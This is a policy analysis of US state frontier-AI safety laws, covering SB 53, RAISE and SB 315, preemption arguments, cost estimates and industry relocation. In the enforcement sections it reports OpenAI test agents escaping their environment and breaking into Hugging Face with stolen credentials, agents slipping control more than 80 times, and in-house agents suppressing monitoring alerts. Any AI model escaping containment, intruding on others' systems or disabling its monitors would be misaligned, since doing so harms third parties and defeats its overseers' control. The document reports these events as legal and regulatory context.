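The duties to publish a framework and transparency reports work as market-based rules, so a developer that left California but kept its customers there would still have to comply. Reports about in-house use are harder to classify. If a Texas company tests an unreleased model in Texas, there is no sale in California to regulate. The company could argue that California was regulating conduct entirely outside its borders, as it could have argued against SB 1047's pre-training duties. California would have a somewhat easier case under SB 53, because sending a summary to a state office is a much lighter burden than securing a model to the state's satisfaction.

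The whistleblower rules depend on location more than any other part of the law, so a developer could probably avoid most of them by moving its safety staff to another state. It would gain very little, because the rules place almost no burden on an honest employer and the rest of SB 53 would still apply.

SB 53 also offers companies a small reason to stay. It calls for a plan to create CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups, housed at the University of California if possible. But that part of the law takes effect only if the legislature funds it.

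### What the companies said

Anthropic was the only frontier developer the committee named as a supporter. It announced its support on September 8 and repeated that it would prefer a federal standard. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and Chamber of Progress opposed the bill. CalChamber, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google and Meta, opposed it unless Wiener made further changes. The committee cautioned that some groups might not have had time to react to the latest amendments.

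In an August letter to Newsom, OpenAI had asked California to treat a developer as complying with state rules if it had signed a safety agreement with the federal government or joined the European Union's code of practice. SB 53 granted part of this request, and only for incident reports. After Newsom signed the bill, OpenAI welcomed what it saw as a path toward consistency with federal rules, and Meta called the law a positive step. Collin McCune, head of government affairs at the venture capital firm a16z, found some provisions thoughtful but objected that the law regulated how companies develop AI, which he thought would hurt startups and protect the largest companies.

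That objection is weaker than it was against SB 1047, because a startup with less than $500 million in revenue has to give the state little more than a short report. A16z had a stronger argument about who should regulate. If every large state wrote its own rules for model development, even light ones, complying with all of them could become expensive.

Republicans in Congress also worried about California setting rules for the whole country, and in 2025 they held a hearing on the "Californication" of AI. Governor Gavin Newsom's office responded with a press release, *Californication of AI?*, telling Ted Cruz, the sponsor of the failed Senate moratorium, to "be quiet". It said California had 33 of the world's top 50 private AI companies, one more than Newsom had counted when he vetoed SB 1047. It also cited data from Carta, which manages share ownership for startups. In that data, the Bay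 Area attracted 51% of American AI startup funding in the year to mid-2025, compared with 11% for New York State.

Those figures are good evidence that the fight over SB 1047 had not already driven the industry away. They don't measure SB 53's effects, because it had not yet taken effect. Newsom was also defending the state's right to make rules that others might follow. In his signing statement, he described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. His critics in Congress objected to California setting a model for other states.

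### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation that a company had violated SB 53 came about five weeks after the law took effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its published safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had not put in place the safeguards that the framework required for such a model. Nolan (2026) reported the dispute for Fortune in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

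These safeguards are meant to protect against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. OpenAI replied that a "high" cybersecurity rating required them only when the model could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability. It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the point in the safety report released with the model. It also admitted having no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relying on substitutes.

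Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, did not find the wording ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that, even if it was, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. The complaint is reasonable because SB 53 gives companies an easy way to change their frameworks. If OpenAI thought its safeguards were broader than it had intended, it could have published an amended framework and explained why.

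The dispute also exposed a weakness in letting developers write the rules that bind them. The attorney general can enforce precise promises more easily than vague ones, whose meaning a company can contest. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets".

OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. The attorney general's office told Fortune it was committed to enforcing California's AI laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. OpenAI could not have avoided the accusation by moving, because the dispute was about a model and a published promise, neither of which depended on an office in San Francisco.

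### California sues OpenAI

In early 2025, Attorney General Rob Bonta's office warned in two advisories that long-standing consumer protection, competition and privacy laws covered AI products, as MLex, a regulatory news service, reported. Later that year, Bonta announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025).

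In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California Attorney General Bonta announced an investigation in September, served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 30 and sued on November 16. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of testing models it knew to be dangerous without adequate safeguards, and of misleading the public about how safely it worked.

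Bonta also accused OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the company had admitted to his office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. Bonta complained that OpenAI's answers to his subpoenas were largely public information and redacted messages. SB 1047 would have given his office an explicit right to see a developer's unredacted safety protocol. SB 53 requires developers to keep unredacted copies for five years but gives the attorney general no special right to demand them.

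OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, objected that the state had singled out one company over a problem that every major AI lab had found. He told the Associated Press that OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the incident, and would keep working with Bonta's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

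### The laws behind the suit

The complaint's caption cites two statutes, neither of which mentions AI. One is the Unfair Competition Law, which bans any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice. The other lets the state sue to end a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights shared by a community or a large number of people.

According to *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the allegedly fraudulent acts include misleading statements about safety, and agents using stolen or false credentials to enter other people's systems. The allegedly unfair acts include building highly capable models without safeguards to match. The alleged nuisance is both the break-ins and the continuing risk to anyone in California with an internet-connected device. Bonta treats that nuisance as also violating the Unfair Competition Law.

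SB 53 does not appear in the caption, the complaint's introduction, or Vinyas's list of claims, although some of the accusations resemble SB 53 violations. Bonta says that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies, which would violate SB 53 if those policies were part of its published framework. A misleading statement about how OpenAI managed catastrophic risk could also violate the law.

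The incident reporting rules fit less well, since most of the 80 incidents probably fell outside them unless someone was hurt or a model had deceived OpenAI in the way the law describes. Boone reported one possible exception. OpenAI had said in October that agents it used in-house could suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. That might count as deceiving the developer to escape its controls, if it also showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI reported it to the state, because SB 53 exempts these reports from public records requests and the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymized summaries, starting in 2027.

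The available remedies may help explain Bonta's choice. SB 53 provides for fines but does not mention court orders, and Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change how it tests models. He has also asked that the company return any money it gained improperly and surrender profits from the alleged violations. The fines in his case are only $2,500 per violation for each defendant, so the state would have to prove 400 violations by one defendant to reach $1 million, the maximum for a single violation of SB 53.

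The older laws also have disadvantages. Courts have disagreed about how broadly public nuisance law applies. A California appeals court let local governments use it to make paint companies pay for removing lead paint from homes, but Oklahoma's supreme court threw out a nuisance judgment against an opioid manufacturer. The process is also slow, and Garrett Baker, replying to Vinyas, doubted that the case would move fast enough to have any effect unless California sought an early temporary order.

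Private groups can also sue under the Unfair Competition Law, although they cannot sue to collect SB 53's penalties. Four nonprofits did so in November 2026. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies as defendants. The nonprofits will have to show that they lost money or property because of the companies' conduct, which could be difficult. But the suit against SpaceX, which is based in Texas, shows that a company headquartered outside California can still be sued there.

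### What federal preemption would leave standing

If Congress overrode every state law written specifically for AI but left general laws alone, California could no longer require safety frameworks, transparency reports or incident reports under SB 53. It could still continue its lawsuit against OpenAI. Frontier developers would be free of the state's most predictable rules, since SB 53 specifies what a company must publish and when. They would still face its least predictable ones, because under the Unfair Competition Law a judge decides what counts as unfair after something has gone wrong.

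This kind of preemption would not end the patchwork of state requirements either. Vinyas compared California's suit with others against OpenAI by Florida, Texas and a group of eight states. Some of those states want the company to disclose incidents, while others want it to stop evaluating or developing new models until third parties have verified that it has adequate safeguards. A court order to stop that work would restrict OpenAI far more than SB 53 does, and it could rest entirely on a general law.

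Without SB 53, the public would also lose a source of information that is available before harm occurs, whereas lawsuits mostly come afterward. The frameworks published under the law also help the state prove that a company misled people, because they record what the company promised. Developers published such policies voluntarily before 2026 and might continue without the law, but they could say less, or stop publishing whenever a policy became inconvenient.

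Congress could go further and protect developers from general laws as well. The 2025 House moratorium would have spared general laws only if they treated AI like comparable systems. California could argue that its suit meets that condition, since it would hold any company responsible for software that broke into other people's computers. OpenAI could reply that an order telling it how to test its models is in effect AI regulation. The last Senate compromise would have made OpenAI's argument easier to win, because it exempted general laws only if they did not unduly burden AI.

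A federal safety standard could also limit such suits without mentioning them, as the airbag case showed. If Congress or an agency deliberately left developers a choice of testing methods, a state court might not be able to punish a company for choosing one of them. The claims that OpenAI misled the public would be harder to block that way, because a rule about testing does not permit a company to deceive people about its tests.

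Fraud claims would also be politically the hardest to take away from the states. Many of the Republicans who turned against the moratorium did so because they wanted states to be able to protect consumers and children from technology companies. A bill that overrides only SB 53 would avoid that fight, but California's attorney general could still pursue fraud claims against OpenAI in the same San Francisco court.

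## New York's RAISE Act, Illinois and the patchwork argument

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after lawmakers agreed to rewrite it along the lines of California's law, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois enacted a third frontier law in July 2026. The complaint about a patchwork can now be tested by checking how much the three laws differ.

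### The bill New York passed

State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores sponsored RAISE. When Bores later ran for Congress, an industry-funded group spent heavily to defeat him. The bill's June text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), was closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53. It applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. It required them to write a safety protocol and put appropriate safeguards in place, and barred them from deploying a model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, caused by a weapon of mass destruction or by a model committing serious crimes on its own.

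The attorney general could ask a court to stop a violation and could seek up to $10 million for a first offense and $30 million for later ones. She could also demand a copy of the protocol, redacted only where federal law required it. Companies had to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests.

Developers had 72 hours to report a "safety incident". This included a model acting without a user's request, the escape of a model's weights and the critical failure of a technical control, provided that the event gave clear evidence of a higher risk of critical harm. If this text had been in force in July 2026, OpenAI would probably have had to tell New York that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

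### What Hochul changed

Technology companies lobbied Hochul over the summer and autumn, and she proposed cutting the bill back, according to Ha (2025), in *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*. She signed the June text on December 19, and lawmakers promised to pass her changes the following year. New York governors often make such deals because they cannot edit a bill before signing it. RAISE was the first major state AI law enacted after President Trump's executive order against such laws, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

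In her signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained of "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". That criticism fits the ban on deployment, since the bill never defined how much risk was unreasonable, but it doesn't fit the rule on test records, which was also removed even though it set out quite precisely what companies had to keep.

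The legislature passed the replacement in March 2026, and Hochul signed it on March 27. The June text was due to take effect 90 days after she had signed that version, so it was technically in force for about a week before the replacement changed the start date.

The replacement text, published by the New York State Senate (2026), removed the ban on risky deployment, the duty to put safeguards in place, the attorney general's access to nearly unredacted protocols and her explicit power to seek court orders. It instead requires a safety framework, transparency reports and summaries of in-house risks, as California's SB 53 does. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the two states' required frameworks and reports as identical.

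Lawmakers also replaced the spending test with California's revenue test, so the main duties now fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. A laboratory that had spent $1 billion on training but sold nothing would have been fully covered under the June 2025 version. Under the final law, it would only have to publish a short report when it releases a model and report critical incidents.

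### What remained stricter than California

New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with California's 15 days, but adopted California's narrow definition of an incident, which mostly covers cases of actual harm. A developer now has to report rare events quickly, but may not have to report a break-in like the one at Hugging Face.

Fines start at $1 million, as in California, and rise to $3 million for later violations. Both figures are a tenth of what the legislature first passed.

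The larger difference is that New York has a regulator. RAISE creates an office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers. Large developers must register with the office every two years, name their main owners and share the office's operating costs. A company that operates a frontier model in New York without registering owes $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. The law does not let the office refuse a registration on the grounds that it thinks a model is dangerous, so registration is only partly like a license.

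The office opened registration in November 2026. Its first full-time employee is Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer who previously ran compliance at an AI security company, according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire* (2026). StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) reports that the attorney general, Letitia James, has set up a separate unit to enforce the act.

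The office can also write rules, including new reporting and publication requirements, without going back to the legislature. Hochul has suggested that the state might look into a "kill switch" for AI systems. A rule requiring one would probably go beyond the office's powers, because the act is about disclosure and the extra requirements it mentions all concern information.

### What New York could lose

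When companies warned that they would leave California, most of the industry's head offices were at stake. New York had much less to lose because none of the leading developers has its headquarters there. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic do have offices in New York City, and the state attracts a modest share of AI startup funding.

Closing those offices would also have achieved little, because the act applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York state". A company that dismissed every employee in Manhattan would still be covered if it sold its model to a bank there. The state also did not seem eager to attract the industry's buildings, since Hochul ordered a one-year halt to the construction of large data centers in July 2026.

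The wording does let developers avoid one duty. A San Francisco company that lets engineers in its New York office work with an unreleased model must send New York summaries of the risks of using that model in-house. It need not do so if it keeps the model out of New York, but this would save little work because it would still have to send California the same summaries.

A developer could more credibly threaten to stop serving New Yorkers. New York has about 6% of the country's people and 8% of its economic output, and its banks and law firms are the kind of customers AI companies most want. A developer that withdrew would lose that revenue to rivals in order to avoid publishing a document that California already requires.

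Hochul still gave the industry most of what it wanted. This suggests that companies can weaken a state bill without a believable threat to leave, and that California might have made some of its concessions even without talk of moving to Texas. But the comparison is imperfect, because by December 2025 Hochul could copy SB 53, which California had negotiated under the threat of relocation.

### Illinois adds an audit

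Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois Senate Bill 315 (SB 315), the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on July 6, 2026. The act repeats long passages of New York's RAISE Act almost word for word, including the definitions of catastrophic risk and of a critical safety incident. It adds whistleblower protections, which RAISE lacks, and bars cities from regulating frontier models.

Its main addition is a yearly independent audit from 2028. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the audit fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must have access to unredacted documents, though the developer can insist that they be read on the developer's premises. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

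The auditor checks whether the company has done what the act and its own framework require, and whether its internal controls work. A company with a weak framework could therefore pass, but the audit partly fixes a weakness in SB 53, under which outsiders often cannot tell whether a developer has kept its promises. The audit would also help other states, because a developer will normally publish one framework for the whole country. If an Illinois auditor finds that a developer broke that framework, the attorneys general of California and New York can read the finding.

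California's legislators dropped audits from SB 53 as a concession to opponents, yet OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, which requires audits, the Daily Herald reported. Large developers can afford auditors more easily than smaller rivals can, but it is hard to call the requirement intolerable when two of the companies that will pay for it supported it.

Illinois also defers to federal rules more than California and New York do. Those two states may accept a federal standard in place of their incident reports. Illinois must look for a federal standard that covers both incident reports and independent audits, and a developer that meets it counts as complying with the whole act. If Congress or a federal agency created such a standard, even as guidance, developers could follow it instead of the Illinois law, even if federal law did not preempt the state's.

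| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations that have over $500 million in yearly revenue | Same, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | Same as California |
| Safety framework | Yes | Yes, on the same ten topics | Yes, on the same ten topics, from 2028 |
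| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| If life is in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Registration | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
| Whistleblower rules | Yes | No | Yes |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, with some duties from 2028 |

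### What one developer has to do

A developer can do most of the work of complying with all three laws once. It can write a single framework, since New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it handles each topic, while Illinois requires only a description of how it "approaches" them, so a framework written for New York also satisfies Illinois. It can also publish one transparency report per model, as long as the risk summaries are machine-readable, as Illinois requires.

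Every three months, a company can send the same summary of risks from its internal use of its models to three state agencies. After a critical incident, it can send one report within 72 hours to New York's oversight office, Illinois's emergency agency and attorney general, and California, which allows 15 days. One internal whistleblower channel can serve both California and Illinois if the company also reports what it learns through the channel to its directors every quarter, as Illinois requires.

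The separate requirements are two registrations with nearly the same questions, two sets of fees and the Illinois audit. A developer can obey all three laws at once, and none of them requires it to change its model for one state.

Penalties do add up across states. A company that breaks its own framework once could owe $1 million in each of the three states, for a total of $3 million. A second violation could cost $1 million in California and $3 million in each of the others, for a total of $7 million. The company would also face three attorneys general who might disagree about what its framework means, which is probably the most serious drawback of having several identical laws. In February 2026, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its framework, and the dispute was over an ambiguous sentence that three offices could interpret in three different ways.

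### How many state AI laws are there?

Critics of the patchwork often cite a much bigger number. Jordan Crenshaw of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce wrote that state legislators had introduced more than 1,100 AI bills in 2025 alone. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, gives a full breakdown in *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), using National Conference of State Legislatures data updated to July 10, 2025. By then legislators had introduced 1,134 bills and enacted 131, or about 12%.

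Texas had enacted 12 of the laws, North Dakota and Utah 10 each, and Montana 9, which does not fit the usual picture of a few Democratic states burdening everyone else. New York had enacted 5 of its 131 bills and California 3 of its 56, though the count ended before autumn, when California's governor signs many bills.

None of the 131 was a frontier safety law, because SB 53 was the first and Newsom did not sign it until September. By December 2026, three states had enacted comprehensive frontier laws. Other state AI laws cover subjects as different as election deepfakes and the software that state agencies buy, and most of them impose no requirements on a company for training a large model. A developer may still have to follow some of them when it sells a chatbot to children or a hiring tool to employers, so they are a real burden on business. That burden is a reason to preempt those laws,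 but it has little bearing on whether to preempt SB 53 or RAISE.

The American Innovators Network, which campaigned for a federal pause on state AI rules, argues in *A Federal Pause on State AI Regulation Is the Pro-Innovation Path Forward* that compliance costs fall hardest on startups with few lawyers. That is generally true of regulation but much less true of the frontier laws, which impose no obligations on a startup that has never trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations.

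### The $600 billion estimate

CCIA's paper is best known for its estimate that federal preemption of state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion from 2026 to 2035, which it suggests is enough to send every adult citizen a check for $2,500. S&P Global (2025) reported this as the saving from a ten-year pause. The total has two parts, both simple enough to check.

The first is a $39 billion saving on government contracts. CCIA expects the government to spend $1.3 trillion on professional services over the decade. It assumes that workers who use AI are 15% more productive and that preemption would raise contractors' use of AI by 20%. Multiplying the two gives a 3% gain, and 3% of $1.3 trillion is $39 billion.

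CCIA offers no evidence for the 20%. Its multiplication also works only if the 20% means 20 more workers in every hundred. If 40 in every hundred already use AI and preemption increases that number by a fifth, only 8 more in every hundred would use it, and the saving would be about $16 billion. Contractors would also have to pass the entire saving on to the government.

The other $561 billion is extra tax revenue. CCIA uses a forecast by the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, that AI will make the economy 1.5% larger by 2035, or about $660 billion a year. The federal government collects about 17.3% of economic output in taxes, so this growth would add $114 billion in revenue in 2035. Adding the smaller amounts from earlier years brings the total to $561 billion over the decade.

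The forecast is about AI, but CCIA treats it as a forecast about preemption. Its table compares an economy with preemption and the whole AI boost against an economy with neither, which is right only if AI would add nothing to the economy for ten years unless Congress overrode the states. CCIA's own figure of 15% for workers who already use AI, in a country with no preemption, contradicts that.

A useful estimate would account for how much of the boost state laws would prevent. Preemption would bring in about $56 billion in taxes if they prevented a tenth of it, and less than $6 billion if they prevented a hundredth. CCIA gives reasons to expect some loss, such as delayed products and higher insurance premiums, but never estimates its size. It also leaves out any savings from harm the state laws might prevent.

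The same economist, Trevor Wagener, had made an earlier version of the estimate while the House moratorium was before Congress. CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025) put the saving at up to $269 billion. By November the estimated contract savings had fallen from $65 billion to $39 billion, and the estimated tax revenue had risen from $204 billion to $561 billion. The increase came from a different calculation of how much AI would add to the economy, not from new evidence about state laws.

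CFO Dive noted that CCIA lobbies for Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google. CCIA published the larger figure while Congress was considering adding preemption to the annual defense bill. Its interest in the outcome matters more because the method behind the figure is unsound.

Even a sound version of the paper would be little help in judging frontier laws, because it covers every state law on AI. Its main example of waste is a contractor that has to certify one model for California and another for New York, which no frontier law requires.

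The Chamber of Commerce's estimate of the cost of comprehensive AI rules nationwide has a similar limitation. It is based on a Common Sense Institute study, which projected that Colorado's AI law would reduce the state's employment by 40,000 jobs and its output by $7 billion. That law dealt with discrimination by automated systems and applied to ordinary businesses that used them, whereas the frontier laws apply to a handful of developers. New York and Illinois will soon have to publish lists of the large developers that have registered.

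### Will the cost rise as more states act?

Complying with three state laws costs little, but the stronger form of the patchwork argument is about complying with ten or thirty. Suppose a developer spends $5 million a year on its framework, reports and evidence, and $200,000 on each state's registration, fees and letters. It would pay $5.6 million a year to comply in three states. If all fifty states adopted the same law, it would pay $15 million, or 3% of revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold. If every state required a different framework, at $5 million each, it would pay $260 million.

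There are good reasons to expect some movement toward the second case. A legislator gets little credit for copying another state's law exactly, and Illinois added its audit less than a year after California passed a law without one. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as an emerging patchwork. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, calls RAISE "another unique state standard", mainly because of its shorter deadline for reporting incidents.

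A developer that sells everywhere also has to meet the strictest version of each rule. One state can require an audit of a framework that the whole country uses, and the other states cannot vote against it. Over time this could raise standards even if most states did not want them to change.

The laws could first conflict over audits. In September 2026 Newsom ordered officials to speed up a new system for auditing the safety of AI models in California. If California asks auditors to judge whether a model is safe, while Illinois asks them to judge whether the company followed its own framework, a developer may need two audits by people with different qualifications. New York's office could also add its own reporting rules at any time.

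So far, however, states have mostly copied one another. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds the "same core regulatory template" in all three laws. New York had a different law ready but gave it up. Legislators also have practical reasons to copy, since a text that companies already follow is easier to defend against the charge that it will drive them away.

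States could reduce the cost further by sharing confidential safety reports. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes doing this through a platform that financial regulators already use. If states also agreed to accept reports filed there, a developer might eventually file once for all of them.

Even if states copy one another's AI laws, some objections remain. Responding to Hochul in September, a White House official complained about "a patchwork of conflicting state laws" and added that the most restrictive states should not dictate national policy. If thirty states adopt California's text, developers will have something close to a single national rule. That would weaken the first complaint but strengthen the second, because states rather than Congress would have set the rule.

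Someone who objects to that has a reason to want federal law regardless of the paperwork costs. But the savings for developers would be modest. If Congress made SB 53 the federal ceiling, developers would still write the same framework and reports. They would avoid two registrations and the Illinois audit, and would answer to one enforcer instead of three.

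## Did AI companies leave California?

Opponents of SB 1047 predicted in 2024 that companies, founders and engineers would leave California. By late 2026, AI companies had far more office space in San Francisco than when the legislature passed the bill, and California was attracting most of the country's venture capital. Some technology businesses left or expanded elsewhere, but the best-known cases had little to do with AI safety laws.

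### Office space

In August 2024, the month of the final votes on SB 1047, OpenAI had 626,600 square feet of offices in San Francisco and Anthropic had 247,735, according to the property news site The Real Deal (2024). By March 2026, OpenAI had more than a million, after subleasing about 280,000 square feet at Dropbox's former headquarters (The Real Deal, 2026). Anthropic passed a million a few weeks later with its third new lease in a month (The Real Deal, *Anthropic crosses 1M sf milestone in SF with third lease*, 2026), giving it roughly four times the space it had 20 months earlier.

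In San Francisco, 23 AI companies occupied 1.1 million square feet of office space in 2022, and about 413 occupied 8.5 million in August 2026, according to figures from the property firm JLL reported in CRE Daily's *AI Now Occupies 10% of San Francisco Office Inventory*. JLL counts AI companies of every size. The 2026 square footage excludes part of the latest large leases because the tenants were still fitting out the space.

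The growth rate is less certain than the current total. JLL's *San Francisco Technology Top 5* (2024) put the 2022 figure at 2.6 million square feet, which would mean that AI space has a little more than tripled since 2022. The newer count implies almost eightfold growth. JLL may have changed its definition of an AI company.

CBRE, a rival firm, counted 7 million square feet in December 2025, about 12% of the city's occupied offices (The Real Deal, 2025). That fits JLL's 10% reasonably well, because JLL's figure is a share of all office space, and about a third of San Francisco's is empty.

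AI companies kept expanding after SB 53 took effect in January 2026. CBRE counted 2.5 million square feet of AI leases in all of 2025, and JLL counted another 2.4 million by August 2026.

Growth in San Francisco could still hide a shift elsewhere if other cities were growing faster. JLL found that AI companies filled 4% of offices in San Jose and less than 1% in New York City. But 1% of New York's offices would be around 7 million square feet (The Real Deal, 2026), so its AI companies may occupy nearly as much space in total. A report by VTS, a property software company, is better evidence that San Francisco attracts AI companies. VTS found that they accounted for 46% of US demand for tech offices, and that a quarter of this was in one San Francisco district (Dina, 2026, *AI is now nearly half of US tech office demand*).

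AI companies that have outgrown San Francisco have often expanded into Silicon Valley. Neely (2026), in *This time, San Francisco’s office boom is flowing south*, cites large leases there by OpenAI and the data company Databricks. These offices are still in California, so opening them does not help the companies avoid the state's laws.

OpenAI has also opened an office of about 49,000 square feet in Bellevue, Washington. CoStar, a property data company, considers this typical of AI companies, which set up a main office in a city such as San Francisco and then expand elsewhere. One of Anthropic's new leases provides about 350 desks in 70,000 square feet, or 200 square feet per desk. At that density, OpenAI's Bellevue office would hold about 245 people and its San Francisco offices more than 5,000.

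### Venture capital

California companies raised $366 billion of venture capital in 2026 up to about August, around 90% of the national total, according to PitchBook data in *Billionaire Tax Threat Hasn’t Stifled Venture Capital Investment*, a *Los Angeles Times* story reprinted by GovTech. The newspaper also wrote that California had raised three times as much as all other states combined, which would make its share 75%. The lower figure seems more likely, because New York raised $27 billion and a 90% share for California would leave only about $14 billion for the other 48 states.

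Anthropic and OpenAI raised half of California's total. Without them, the state's share would fall from 90% to about 82%, or from 75% to 60%, but California would still be well ahead.

Investment within San Francisco is even more concentrated. Its companies raised about $281.5 billion in the first three quarters of 2026, and four of them raised 86% of that, according to the property firm Cushman & Wakefield in PwC's *Markets to Watch*. The others raised roughly $39 billion, more than companies in New York State had raised by August. So San Francisco startups were not short of money, even though their investors had predicted in 2024 that most startups would have to move.

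The concentration also makes a relocation threat more powerful. If one of the four largest companies moved its head office, California's share of investment would drop sharply even if every startup stayed. The state budget depends on the boom too. GovTech reported that income tax on stock market gains had helped turn a forecast deficit of $12.6 billion into an expected surplus of $4.5 billion.

Venture capital figures are a poor measure of where AI work happens, because databases usually credit a whole deal to the state where the company is headquartered. For example, OpenAI can raise money in San Francisco and spend much of it on chips in Texas.

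### What left or grew elsewhere

Technology employment in California has fallen since 2022, and the state's share of the country's technology jobs has fallen too. The AI industry has grown, but not enough to make up for job cuts at older and bigger companies. The Real Deal reported that by August 2024, Big Tech had cut its office space in San Francisco by nearly half, leaving 37% of the city's offices vacant.

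Much of that decline came before Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, so the bill cannot have caused that part. Remote work and the layoffs after the pandemic hiring boom are more likely explanations. The decline does weaken the claim that California can regulate and tax technology companies without risk, because a state that has already lost jobs for other reasons has more cause to worry about losing the rest.

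The closest thing to a frontier developer leaving California is the move of Elon Musk's SpaceX, which now owns xAI, to a Texas headquarters. Musk did not blame AI regulation for the move, and he supported SB 1047, so the case is not evidence that an AI safety law drove anyone out. It does show that a founder with strong political views may relocate a company even when a cost calculation would favor staying.

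Developers have also built their largest data centers outside California, such as OpenAI's in Texas and xAI's in Tennessee. These projects need a lot of land and electricity, both of which are expensive in California, and building them elsewhere does not exempt a company from SB 53. California loses construction work and property tax when a data center goes to Texas, but it would probably have lost most of that work and revenue even without an AI law.

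Business groups in Colorado have complained about companies leaving the state and partly blamed regulation, including the state's 2024 law on discrimination by automated systems. Legislators postponed the law's start from February to June 2026, so a company that left before then had not yet had to comply with it. The company might have left to avoid future costs, but moving its head office would not have ended its duties if it kept its customers in Colorado. Attributing a departure to the law would require knowing what the company did in Colorado, when it decided to leave and what other factors it considered, such as taxes or rent.

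### OpenAI's talk of leaving

The clearest threat to leave California concerned OpenAI's corporate structure. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later added a for-profit arm to raise money. In 2025 it wanted to reorganize that arm so investors could hold ordinary shares, and a $19 billion funding deal depended on the change. A coalition of foundations, nonprofits and unions asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to make sure the plan did not break the state's charity laws. He and his counterpart in Delaware could each have sued or set conditions.

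In September 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's leaders had discussed leaving California as a "last ditch effort" if the state obstructed the plan, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal*. OpenAI told the *San Francisco Chronicle* that it was proud to be a California company and had "no plans to leave", as quoted in Hoodline's *OpenAI Denies WSJ Claim Executives Weighed California Exit Amid Regulatory Heat* (2025). The report and the denial could both be accurate, since a company can discuss a move without planning one. OpenAI never made the threat in public, but Bonta could have learned of it from the press coverage.

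The threat to leave California was mainly a way to hurt the state if it rejected OpenAI's restructuring plan, since leaving would not have been a reliable way to escape the state attorney general's authority. His *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which settled his review of the plan, cites state laws giving his office authority over out-of-state charities that do business or hold assets in California. OpenAI's nonprofit, a Delaware corporation, was already subject to those laws. Delaware's attorney general would also have kept her power over the plan wherever OpenAI had its offices. Moving thousands of employees would probably have taken longer than the investors were willing to wait.

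OpenAI assured Bonta that it would stay, and the two sides signed the settlement on October 27. Bonta agreed not to object to the reorganization. Under the settlement, the nonprofit would keep control of the new company, and its safety committee could halt the release of a model. Bonta told Fortune (2025) that he had also secured "a commitment that OpenAI will remain right here in California".

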